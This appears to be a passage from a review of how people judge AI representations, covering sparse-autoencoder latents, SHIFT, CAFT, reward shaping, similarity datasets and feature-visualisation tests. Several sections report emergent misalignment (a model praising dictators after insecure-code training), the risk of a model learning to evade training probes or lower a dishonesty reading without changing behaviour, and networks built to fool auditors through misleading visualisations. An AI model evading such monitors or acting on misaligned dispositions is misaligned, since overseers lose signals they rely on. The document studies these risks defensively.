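Marks and colleagues asked people to describe latents and rate how interpretable they were from 0 to 100. Random latents averaged 53, compared with 33 for random neurons, the model's own units. The latents with the most influence on a task about professions averaged 82. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, and other people might have found the latents harder to interpret. A high rating also doesn't mean the description is right. A stricter check is an intruder test, in which a judge must find the one example that does not activate a latent.

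### Trimming a classifier

Marks and colleagues used judgments of relevance to repair a classifier built on Pythia-70M. They had trained it to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in the training biographies was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier could therefore succeed by detecting gender. Their repair method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. The researchers estimate how much the classifier's performance on the training data would change if they set each latent to zero, and keep the most influential ones.
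2. They inspect each of these and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. They set the irrelevant latents to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If they wish, they then retrain the classifier on the same data.

The first step left 67 latents. The researchers inspected all of them and removed 55. They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

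| Treatment | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Worst group correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Remove the 55 latents people chose | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Remove them and retrain | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Remove 55 latents chosen automatically | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Train on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, the classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although its training data included no male nurses or female professors. The automatic method removed the latents that contributed most to predicting gender in the balanced data. It did no better than the reviewers, even though it used labels they didn't have.

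This is weaker evidence for human judgment than it looks. Any two choices of 55 latents from 67 share at least 43, so the two methods had to choose mostly the same latents, and the comparison did not include a random choice of 55. The researchers had also built the gender shortcut into the data. They intend SHIFT for cases where nobody knows the shortcut in advance, which would make the reviewer's job harder.

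### Removing concepts during fine-tuning

SHIFT changes a classifier that has already learned a shortcut, whereas Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) tries to prevent a language model from learning one during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts it to a particular task. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) tests CAFT mainly on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. In the original case, described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code.

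CAFT works as follows:

1. The researchers fine-tune a model in the usual way and record its activity on the training data or on its own replies to ordinary chat prompts.
2. They look for candidate directions in this activity. They either rank the latents of a sparse autoencoder or use principal component analysis, which finds the directions that account for most of the difference in activity between the original and the fine-tuned model.
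3. They read the texts with the most extreme values in each direction and mark the directions that stand for unwanted concepts.
4. They fine-tune the original model on the same data, removing the marked directions from its activity throughout.
5. They then run the new model normally, without removing anything.

Step 4 uses a projection. For a single direction v of length 1, the activity x becomes

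$$x' = x - (v \cdot x)\, v$$

If v is (0.6, 0.8) and x is (5, 5), then v · x is 7, and subtracting 7v from x gives x′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. The model then has to use other directions to fit the training data. But the projection also weakens any useful concept whose direction overlaps with v. A concept along (1, 0), for instance, would keep only 80% of its strength.

Casademunt and colleagues report that CAFT reduced misaligned answers tenfold after training on insecure code, and the models could still write insecure code. Removing principal components reduced misaligned answers 18-fold in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and sixfold in a Mistral model with 24 billion. Removing latents was less effective in both. Some of the removed directions responded to text about illegal activities, violence or secrets. CAFT doesn't seem to work simply by making a model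 learn less, because models trained on fewer examples were much more misaligned than CAFT models that wrote equally insecure code.

The other two tasks were multiple-choice problems with a shortcut that worked on every training example but gave the wrong answer in the test. In one, the model had to choose the pronoun that fitted a sentence grammatically and ignore the association between gender and profession. In the other, it saw two questions on different topics, each with its own answers, and had to learn to ignore one of the questions. CAFT raised test accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and latents worked better than principal components on these tasks. CAFT failed when one question was about subject-verb agreement and the other about pronouns, because the researchers struggled to find separate directions for two closely related ideas.

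### What human judgment adds

Casademunt and colleagues chose the directions themselves. On the insecure-code task, removing the directions they chose reduced misalignment more than removing random directions or simply the highest-ranked ones. Automated interpretation saved time but was not as good as theirs. In their summary, they do not say how many directions they reviewed, only that they interpreted "a top subset" of the ranked latents and that this took a significant amount of manual work.

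*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) suggests why the highest-ranked directions are a poor choice. The paper ranked latents by how much their activation changed during misaligned fine-tuning, then classified the top 200 by hand from their written explanations. Most had no apparent connection with alignment. For instance, some tracked the structure of a prompt or conversation, and others responded to particular words. If the same is true of the models used with CAFT, removing the highest-ranked directions would mostly remove harmless features.

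Researchers can also narrow down such a list without human reviewers. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) chose 20 latents without asking anyone what they meant. They started with the latents that changed most during misaligned fine-tuning, then tested how each one affected the models' answers, using a language model as the judge. They kept a latent only if pushing the original model's activity along its direction made that model more misaligned, and pushing the misaligned model's activity the other way made it less so.

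Fine-tuning included a penalty that applied only when one of these latents moved in the harmful direction from its value in the original model. For a latent that rises with misalignment, an increase from 0.4 to 1.0 gives a penalty proportional to 0.6², or 0.36, while a decrease from 0.4 to 0.3 gives none. Averaged over six kinds of bad training data, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% and performance on the trained task by about 4%. Penalising random latents, or the latents that had changed most, reduced misalignment only partially or not at all.

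These results make human review seem less necessary, at least when developers know what has gone wrong. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu needed a misaligned model and prompts that revealed this. Casademunt and colleagues designed CAFT for failures that may not show up in tests, so they chose not to use any examples of the bad behaviour. They concede that, for emergent misalignment, adding examples of good behaviour would probably work better.

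However, the reviewers knew they were looking for signs of misalignment. A reviewer who sees a latent for "secrets" may mark it as unwanted because they have read about models that behave badly after training on insecure code. Without that knowledge, they might reasonably think a model needs to understand secrets. Neither CAFT nor SHIFT has shown that people can pick out the harmful latents without being told what the failure is.

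Removing too much can also prevent useful learning. Nadaf had a model with 14 billion parameters process the same text under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activity gave a small set of directions without human review. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data, whereas the CAFT models had kept theirs. The two studies used different models and training data, so this doesn't establish that human selection is why the CAFT models kept the behaviour.

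### Turning features into a reward

People can also decide how much a feature should count in training. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model whose representation consists of sparse autoencoder features. People can therefore see which features raised a reply's score, and developers can adjust the model when preferences change.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, let people inspect the preference data before training starts. They run a sparse autoencoder on pairs of replies and group latents that behave alike. They then look for groups that are more active in the replies people preferred than in the ones they rejected. An interface shows these differences with examples and a machine-written summary, and the user decides which concepts the model shouldn't learn. One way to carry out that decision is to subtract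 a score for the concept from the reward:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, s(x, y)$$

Here r is the original reward for reply y to prompt x, s measures how strongly the reply expresses the concept, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a reply full of bold text has a reward of 2.0 and a score of 1.5 for bold text, while a plainer reply has a reward of 1.7 and a score of 0.2. With λ = 0.5, their new rewards are 1.25 and 1.6, so the plainer reply now has the higher reward.

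The displays helped predict what a model would learn. Across the whole dataset, differences between preferred and rejected replies closely predicted how groups of latents would change in the model's own replies (R² = 0.9). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58). Bhalla and colleagues found examples in a widely used public dataset that taught models to comply with unsafe requests, and training on it did make their model less safe. Changing the reward was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. The researchers checked the displays themselves, so these results don't show how well other users would do.

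Other work uses internal features as a training signal without asking people to review them. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, that read a model's activity to detect false claims and judge attempts to correct them. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model with access to web search. The probes then rewarded another copy of the model for retracting or correcting its mistakes.

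The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote, which made later claims more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had judged every attempt.

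*SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses latents to assign credit to parts of a solution. A model makes several attempts at a problem, and an automatic checker marks the final answers. Each word or word fragment then gets more credit if its latents resemble those in correct attempts, and less if they resemble those in incorrect ones. This improved average results by up to 6.63% on mathematics and 5.57% on coding. The method needs no descriptions of the latents, because the checker determines which attempts are correct.

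### Descriptions that miss what a latent does

People who review latents see a small sample of texts, and more than one description may fit it. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often named a topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammar, such as the highlighted words all being plural nouns. If a latent detects plural nouns and its strongest examples come from political articles, both descriptions fit. A reviewer who wants a classifier to ignore politics might then remove a latent that the classifier needs for grammar.

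Showing reviewers what happens when the latent is switched off can help, because removing a plural-noun latent should affect grammar in other texts too. BLOCK-EM goes further and tests whether a latent can cause or reduce the unwanted behaviour. A designer could use these tests to check a reviewer's choices, but would again need some way to recognise the behaviour.

Even a correctly described latent may cover only part of a concept. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning one kind of formatting at a time, such as bold text, tables or emoji. Most methods also reduced the other kinds. Methods that used latents affected the other kinds less, but often reduced the intended kind less too. The researchers suggest that a sparse autoencoder may use one latent for bold text in Markdown documents and another for bold text in LaTeX documents. If so, someone who correctly marks the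 Markdown latent has dealt with only some of the bold text. Grouping related latents before showing them to people should help, provided the groups match the concept.

Longer training can expose the same problem. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained their models for more epochs, or passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty. They found new latents in the same layer that could produce it, and penalising these as well kept misalignment lower. This suggests that the original 20 latents did not cover every direction that could carry the behaviour. Casademunt and colleagues acknowledge that CAFT has a similar weakness, because the model may represent an unwanted concept outside the directions they removed, or learn a different unwanted behaviour that nobody anticipated.

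### Features that become worse indicators

A feature may be a good indicator of a behaviour until training starts to optimise it. If training rewards a low reading for dishonesty, the model can lower the reading by becoming more honest or by changing in some way that leaves its behaviour the same. The more strongly training optimises the reading, the less we can infer from a low value, and people may lose a feature they had hoped to use for monitoring.

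Prasad and colleagues partly answer this objection. They run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which reads the text produced by the model being trained. Changes to the latter's internal activity therefore can't affect the reward unless they change its text. They also reward the model for keeping its text clear and on topic. In their experiment, the probes remained useful, and choosing among corrections worked equally well whether the probes read the frozen copy or the trained model. They conclude that the model found it easier to learn to correct mistakes than to evade the probes, but accept that this might change with further training.

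Freezing the copy does not stop the probe from misjudging text. If the probe mistakes a confident but false correction for a true one, training will encourage more false corrections. Prasad and colleagues checked for this with Gemini, which had also supplied the probe's labels, so both the probe and the check could miss an error that Gemini makes consistently. They also audited labels by hand. Human judgment may be more useful for such checks than for reviewing every latent, especially if people read the model's text without seeing the probe's scores.

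## How reliably people judge representations

A judgment about a representation can be reliable in three senses: judges agree with one another, they are right about what the representation does, or their answers improve the learner. A judgment can be reliable in one sense without being reliable in the others. Suppose a unit in a vision model responds to water, and ten people look at photographs that activate it. If every photograph includes a boat, all ten may wrongly label the unit "boats". An eleventh person who writes "water" would be right despite disagreeing with the rest, but the correct label won't improve the model if the unit has no effect on its answers. Answers can also help a learner when people often disagree, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of questions.

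### How far people agree about similarity

The THINGS odd-one-out dataset is one of the largest sets of similarity judgements, with 4.7 million answers from about 12,000 people. Each question showed photographs of three objects, and the person picked the one least like the other two. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* describes the 1,854 objects as representative of American English, so the answers concern things people can easily recognise and name.

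Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, explain how to estimate the noise ceiling for these answers:

1. Thirty people answer the same 1,000 questions.
2. For each question, the researchers set one person's answer aside and find the most common answer among the other 29.
3. They check whether the answer they set aside matches it.
4. They repeat this for every person and every question, and average the results.

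The ceiling is 67.8%, while guessing would give 33.3%, so a model that predicts 65% of the answers is close to the best possible score. But the ceiling doesn't show where the disagreement lies. A ceiling of about 68% could mean that people are unanimous on 52% of the questions and guess on the rest, or that every question divides them in the same way, with 68% choosing one object and 16% choosing each of the others. In the first case, asking more people won't settle the questions they guess on, and a designer should drop those questions. In the second, a majority vote will usually find the common answer. Looking at the answers question by question can therefore help a designer decide how many people to ask.

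*Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* reports such a breakdown for finer differences. The researchers collected four answers to each of 1,218 similarity questions about wood samples. All four answers agreed on 47% of the questions, three agreed on 36%, and the answers split evenly on 17%. The paper combines the first two groups and concludes that people were consistent on 83% of the questions. This measure is generous, since four people guessing between two options would give at least three matching answers 62.5% of the time. Unanimous answers are better evidence, because guessing would produce them only 12.5% of the time.

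People sometimes disagree because they are judging different features, not because someone was careless. In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, participants arranged pictures of objects by similarity. The arrangements were significantly correlated for 118 of the 120 possible pairs of participants. One participant, whose arrangement was unlike the others, reported sorting the objects by shape instead of by category. A learner that treated this person's answers as noise would discard consistent judgments about shape.

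### How similarity depends on context

An embedding represents similarity as distance, an idea the psychologist Amos Tversky rejected in 1977. Born and colleagues recount that Tversky had evidence that people's similarity judgments are asymmetric and depend on context. The distance from A to B always equals the distance from B to A, but people may say that North Korea is more like China than China is like North Korea. They may also change their minds about which two things are alike when another is added to the comparison.

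In 1986 Robert Nosofsky showed that distances can still predict people's judgments very well if the weight of each feature depends on the context. We can write this as

$$d_c(x, y)^2 = \sum_k w_{k,c}\,(x_k - y_k)^2$$

where x_k and y_k are the values of feature k for the two items, and w_{k,c} is its weight in context c. Take the three mug paths compared earlier, where A and B differ only by 80 cm in distance from the laptop, and A and C only by 10 cm in height. With equal weights of 1, the squared distance is 6,400 between A and B and 100 between A and C, so A is more like C. If the mug is empty and the weight of laptop distance falls to 0.01, the squared distance between A and B becomes 64, and A is now more like B. The participants who struggled to trade off height against laptop distance in the SIRL study had, in effect, to choose these weights for themselves. Changing the weights doesn't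 answer Tversky's point about asymmetry, though, because the formula still gives the same distance in both directions.

Even a plain odd-one-out question has a context, since the third object affects how people see the other two. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) defines the similarity of two images as the probability that people put them together across many third images. This average is useful for a general-purpose embedding but may not fit any particular task.

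Born and colleagues studied context directly, using answers from people who saw one image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. They treated the central image as the context and made six triplets from each answer by combining the two picks with each of the six rejected images. One triplet is a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model that ignores the context makes the dog the odd one out, perhaps because the other two are vehicles. When the central image is a deer, people make the canoe the odd one out, and so does a model that uses the central image to reweight its embedding.

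A version of DINOv2 already tuned on human judgments predicted 57.7% of the choices with its original embedding. Further tuning without context raised this to 59.8%, and adding context raised it to 68.7%. Some of the gain from context may come from how the researchers built the triplets. People judged only whether their two picks were like the central image, not whether the picks were like each other. A model given the central image could therefore find the rejected image by checking which of the three least resembles the central one. Born and colleagues acknowledge that their construction may have introduced regularities of this kind. Only one person answered each question, so the data don't directly show how much people agree once the context is fixed.

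A designer can set the context by stating it, so that people at least know which question they are answering. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* describes a study of 190 THINGS objects in which people judged similarity by appearance, by meaning or by the settings in which objects occur, depending on their instructions.

### What similarity answers can establish about a model

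People who answer similarity questions never see a model's representation, but researchers use their answers to decide which of several models represents objects most like people do. Avitan and Golan tested whether this works. They fitted a linear map from each of 20 vision models' embeddings to the THINGS answers. They then used one fitted model at a time to generate artificial answers with as much randomness as real people's answers. They refitted all 20 models to these artificial answers from scratch and checked which model best predicted those answers.

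The model that had generated the answers was picked as the best match less than 80% of the time, even with millions of answers. Guessing would pick it 5% of the time, so the answers do contain a lot of information about which model is right. Errors occur because a flexible map can reshape a wrong model until it resembles the right one. The errors were also systematic, with some models picked too often and others too rarely. The problem may be worse with real people, because the right model may not be among the 20.

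So high accuracy on human answers shows that a fitted embedding predicts those answers well, but not that the original model organised objects as people do. This limitation matters less to a designer who only wants a better embedding, as the gains from tuning on NIGHTS showed.

### Finding the text that doesn't belong

To review a sparse autoencoder's latent, people need the texts that activate it to have something recognisable in common. The intruder test for this comes from 2009 work on topic models, in which people looked for the word that didn't belong in a topic. The intruder is easy to spot in "goal, referee, league, butter, stadium", but people can only guess if the topic's own words have nothing in common.

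Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the test to latents. The judge sees five short texts. Four activate the latent, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. Highlights mark the activating words in the four texts and randomly chosen words in the intruder, so the presence of highlighting doesn't reveal the intruder. All four activating texts come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, which lets the researchers compare strong and weak activations.

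Human judges found the intruder 65% of the time on average, where guessing would give 20%. For the strongest activations, they found it 78% of the time. Assuming a judge either sees the pattern or guesses, they saw it in about 56% of all trials and about 73% of those with the strongest activations. Accuracy varied widely between latents, with a third scoring above 80% and one in seven below 30%.

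Two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87, but they were compared on only 40 latents, with three to five trials each, so a single answer could change a latent's score by 20 to 33 percentage points. The correlation shows only that the judges found the same latents easy. They could have had different ideas of what those latents stood for. Both judges co-wrote the paper and knew the method well, and the language model had only 135 million parameters. Less experienced judges, or latents from a much larger model, might produce quite different results.

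Language models can take the test too. Across 56 latents, Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores correlated with human scores at 0.84, although the model usually scored lower than people did. It could therefore plausibly be used to screen out incoherent latents before people spend time on them.

Paulo and Belrose avoid asking anyone to describe a latent, because a clumsy description can make a coherent latent look uninterpretable. They count a latent as interpretable if people can pick out an intruder, a text that doesn't activate it, from among texts that do. This is a sensible way to measure coherence, but someone who finds the intruder may still describe the latent by topic and overlook grammar, a mistake Marks and colleagues noticed among their raters.

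A latent's meaning may also change with the strength of its activation. The researchers had another language model try to pick out one weakly activating text from among four strongly activating ones. If the latent meant the same thing at every strength, accuracy should have been near 20%, but it reached 51%. Someone who reads only the strongest examples may therefore write a description that fits the weaker ones badly.

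### Predicting what activates a vision unit

In experiments on image models, people must apply what they have learned to new pictures, which requires more than judging coherence. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed ten people reference images for one unit of an image classifier, including some that activated it strongly and some that activated it very little. The participants then saw two new photographs and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more.

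The strongly activating references were either photographs or feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that an algorithm makes by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase a unit's activation. People chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with visualisations, and close to 50% without references. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did not differ significantly from lay people, so this kind of judgment doesn't seem to require training in machine learning.

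In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) then tested whether people could tell what in a picture activated a unit. They took a photograph that strongly activated the unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different area. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. People had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' heads should choose the copy in which the head is visible.

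| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Feature visualisations | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

Choosing between partly covered copies of one photograph is harder than choosing between two different photographs, because the copies look much more alike and a square of fixed size may not cover exactly the part that matters. The fairest comparison for each task is therefore with people who did it without references. References improved accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points when people chose between different photographs, but by only about seven when they chose between the covered copies.

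People score above chance even without references (60%), because they can use simple rules that have nothing to do with the particular unit. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is still visible gives 63%, and so does always choosing the copy whose square covers a plainer area. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the recruits, so inattention is unlikely to explain the result. People also agreed with one another only moderately, with average agreement of at most 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

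### How the easy test flatters people

The 92% score for choosing between two photographs is also less impressive than it looks, because the photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activation. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the test on 767 units from nine models and collected more than 130,000 answers. With photographs as references, people scored about 80%, and larger or newer models were no easier to understand.

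For two of the models, the researchers then drew the test photographs from slightly less extreme activations, around the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were feature visualisations. The units people understood best in the easier test weren't reliably the ones they understood best in the harder one. Because 99% of images activate a unit less strongly than those at the 99th percentile, a reviewer who can predict only the extremes knows little about how the unit behaves on ordinary images.

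Another flaw in the test is that people can sometimes choose correctly by eliminating the photograph that looks like the weakly activating references. In a control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, the researchers replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which show almost nothing about what activates it. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for one network, ResNet-50, and 53.6% for another, ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 scored higher in the original test, 83% to 80%, but ViT-B/32 scores higher if we subtract each network's control accuracy, by about 26 percentage points to 23.

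People may also choose correctly by matching appearances. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023), a program chose the photograph that most resembled one of the strongly activating references on a general measure of image similarity. It partly reproduced people's choices for units in early layers, but less well for later ones. The program had no description of the unit, so a person's correct choice doesn't prove that they have one.

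### Pictures that mislead the judge

Careful judges will still go wrong if the display misrepresents the unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose feature visualisations have nothing to do with how their units respond to photographs. In one example, F is a unit that responds to feathers and D is a unit that responds to donuts. The researchers add a detector E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. We can write the new unit A as

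$$A = \max(D - kE,\, 0) + \max(F - k(1 - E),\, 0)$$

where k is a very large number. Suppose D is 2, F is 5 and k is 1,000. For a photograph, E is 1, so the donut part is zero and A is 5. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so the feather part is zero and A is 2. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but an algorithm that tries to maximise A from random noise will produce a donut. When the researchers did this to every unit in a network's final layer, its classification accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could use such a trick to deceive an outside auditor who relied on these pictures.

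Most networks contain no such trick, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary one. They compared how its earlier layers responded to visualisations of its final units, such as the unit for cats, and to photographs. Through the first two thirds of the network, the response to a cat visualisation resembled the response to cat photographs about as little as it resembled the response to photographs of other things. The similarity increased only in later layers. A visualisation can therefore activate the cat unit strongly without showing how the network normally recognises cats.

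Their mathematical argument is that the highest and lowest points of a function reveal very little about the rest of it. Consider two possible units whose input is a single number x between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = x^{10} \qquad g(x) = 1 - (1 - x)^{10}$$

The functions f and g both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their extreme examples are identical. But at x = 0.5, f is about 0.001 and g is about 0.999. Someone who has seen only the extremes can't tell whether an input of 0.5 barely or almost fully activates the unit. Geirhos and colleagues prove that this problem remains for neural networks in general, even under fairly strong assumptions about the unit.

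This result concerns what visualisations can guarantee, and they are probably more reliable for most real units. People in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues chose correctly 82% of the time with visualisations, so the pictures usually contain some information. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to form ideas about a unit, but not to confirm those ideas. They also suggest always showing real examples, but warn that someone with access to the model can manipulate those too.

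### Tests from 2026

Newer experiments mostly use sparse autoencoders and ask people to locate or describe a feature instead of choosing between two pictures. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, and maps of where in each photograph it was active. They then clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is the most active spot, the median score ranged from 71 to 86 across six models.

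These results are more encouraging than those of the covering experiment. The maps come from a method that hides random parts of an image and measures the effect on the feature, so people could often point to the part that mattered. But the researchers tested only features important to the model's predictions, and people had already seen from the example maps where to look. People might do worse on a random sample of features, or without the maps.

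In another task, participants described a feature in words and rated their confidence. Their confidence was a poor guide to which models they understood. They were most confident about DINOv2, but its features had the lowest score for location and the least agreement between descriptions. Designers therefore shouldn't choose between models by reviewers' confidence, though this comparison of six models doesn't show whether confidence could help rank the features within one model.

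In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared how well people name a feature with how well they predict its activation. Sixteen people studied two sparse autoencoder units, and most correctly identified them as "branches" and "water". They had more trouble predicting how strongly each unit would respond to different parts of new images. The average correlation between their predictions and the true activations was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, with large differences between people. A language model that saw only written descriptions of the image parts reached 0.66 and 0.88.

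Seven of the 16 people correctly identified all or nearly all of the six test images that did not activate the unit at all. They had described the unit in more detail than the others had. A single word may therefore be too vague to predict where a feature is absent, and an interface could ask reviewers to say what a feature excludes as well as what it includes. The study covered only two units, so we can't use it to estimate how often people name features correctly in general.

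The researchers also calculated several automatic measures of interpretability for 27 combinations of model, autoencoder and image collection. Most of the expected correlations between the measures did not appear. The language model's score correlated with people's scores across 14 images (r = 0.62), but the confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Designers therefore can't yet rely on an automatic score to predict which features people would understand.

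### Why recognising a pattern isn't enough

To understand a feature's causal role, a person needs to know what in the input activates it and what its activation changes in the output. Looking at examples gives some evidence about the input but almost none about the output. In the earlier example, the latent for female-associated words has an activation of 2 and the latent for nursing has an activation of 1. If the model's score for "nurse" depends only on the nursing direction, with a weight of 3, the first latent adds nothing to the score and the second adds 3. Reviewers could describe perfectly what activates each latent and still not know that only the second affects the score.

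*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point about image models, where similar-looking examples may not show that a feature influences what the model does. Paulo and Belrose mention a stricter test, which replaces a model's real activations with predicted ones while it runs. If the predictions captured everything that mattered, the model should work almost as well as before. They had tried this in earlier work, with mostly negative results.

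People's judgments are most reliable when they can see the answer directly. They can usually say which of three objects is the odd one out in a stated respect, or find the intruder among texts that strongly activate a coherent latent. People who corrected concept bottleneck models caught a larger share of the mistakes about birds' markings than of those about the tone of emails. Judgments are less reliable for ordinary activations, and less reliable still when people must predict the effect of changing the input. A reviewer who has seen only activating examples is mostly guessing about how a feature affects the output.

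A computer can first estimate how much each feature affects the output, as in SHIFT, and people can then judge whether the model should use that feature. Showing people examples that activate the feature weakly, as well as ones that activate it strongly, should help them describe it correctly.

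## Running a feedback study and testing whether it paid

The best kind of feedback to ask for depends on what the judges know and what the learner lacks. If a robot has no measure of its distance from a laptop and its owner can name the problem, a few feature traces or a sentence may be enough. Similarity questions work better if the owner can see that some paths are alike but can't say why. If the robot already measures the distance but gives it too little weight, the owner should state preferences, because the representation doesn't need repair. Fitting a simple function to the embedding, as described earlier, can show whether the distance is missing.

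The type of task also affects which features people attend to. *What does perceived similarity measure?* (Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues, 2025) compared eight similarity tasks, each with 100 online participants. For pictures of natural objects, response-time tasks mainly captured visual features, sorting tasks mainly captured meaning, and tasks in which people chose between items captured both. The differences were smaller for more abstract images.

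Instructions can narrow the question further. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* asked people judging appearance to think about size, colour and shape, and people judging concepts to think about what each object is for.

### Speed and consistency of the formats

*Learning Perceptual Kernels for Visualization Design* (Demiralp, Bernstein and Heer, 2014) tested five formats on 600 online workers, who judged the shapes, colours and sizes of chart symbols. The times and the variation between people in this table are for sets of ten symbols. The last column also includes sets of 16.

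| Format | Seconds per answer | Seconds in total | Variation between people | Average correlation with other formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a pair from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 181 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Rate a pair from 1 to 9 | 3.6 | 200 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Which of two is closer to a reference? | 2.5 | 346 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Which of three is the odd one out? | 3.2 | 439 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| Arrange all the symbols on a screen | – | 43 | 0.04 | 0.77 |

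Demiralp and colleagues recommend the reference question unless time or cost rules it out. But judging from the times, each person answered about 138 reference questions and rated only 55 pairs. People could have rated every pair nearly twice in the time the reference questions took, so the table doesn't show which format works better given equal time.

A reference item can also reveal differences that the odd-one-out question misses. Suppose A and B are 0.1 apart, A and C are 0.8 apart, and B and C are 0.9 apart. C is clearly the odd one out, but that answer doesn't show whether C is closer to A or to B. Making C the reference forces the person to decide. But *VICE* (2022) suggests that people who see a reference may pick its most prominent feature and compare the other items on that alone, whereas people without one have to consider all three pairs. This is speculation, but it's a reason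 to prefer the odd-one-out question when the aim is to discover features nobody has listed.

Arranging items on a screen is fast because moving one item changes its distance from all the others. Verheyen, White and Storms (2020), in *A Comparison of the Spatial Arrangement Method and the Total-Set Pairwise Rating*, had people judge birds, vehicles, vegetables and sports. Arrangements took significantly less time than ratings but were less reliable, meaning that different people's answers agreed less. A designer can make up for this by recruiting more people. If one format has reliability ρ_O and the designer wants reliability ρ_D, the number of people must grow by a factor of

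$$k = \frac{\rho_D\,(1-\rho_O)}{\rho_O\,(1-\rho_D)}$$

Suppose ratings have a reliability of 0.90 and arrangements 0.80. Then k is 2.25. If an arrangement takes a quarter as long as rating, as it roughly did for Demiralp and colleagues, arrangements reach the same reliability with 56% as much human time.

However, adding more people can't correct a bias they all share. Someone arranging birds on a flat screen has only two dimensions to use, so if they see three differences, they have to leave one out. Verheyen and colleagues also found that arrangements are biased against representations made of separate features, such as whether a bird can fly. *Characterizing the semantic and form-based similarity spaces of the mental lexicon* describes a partial remedy, in which people arrange several subsets of the items. Salmon and chicken may be far apart among animals that swim or fly but close together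 among things to eat. When Verheyen and colleagues tried using several subsets, the spatial bias remained.

Rating every pair takes a long time when there are many items. *Similarity ratings for basic-level categories from the Nosofsky et al. (2018) database* reports that rating all 66 pairs of 12 items can take five to ten minutes, and that people get tired and their standards drift over a long session. Verheyen and colleagues reduced the time by having each person rate only half the pairs, which made the ratings somewhat less reliable.

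### More answers from each screen

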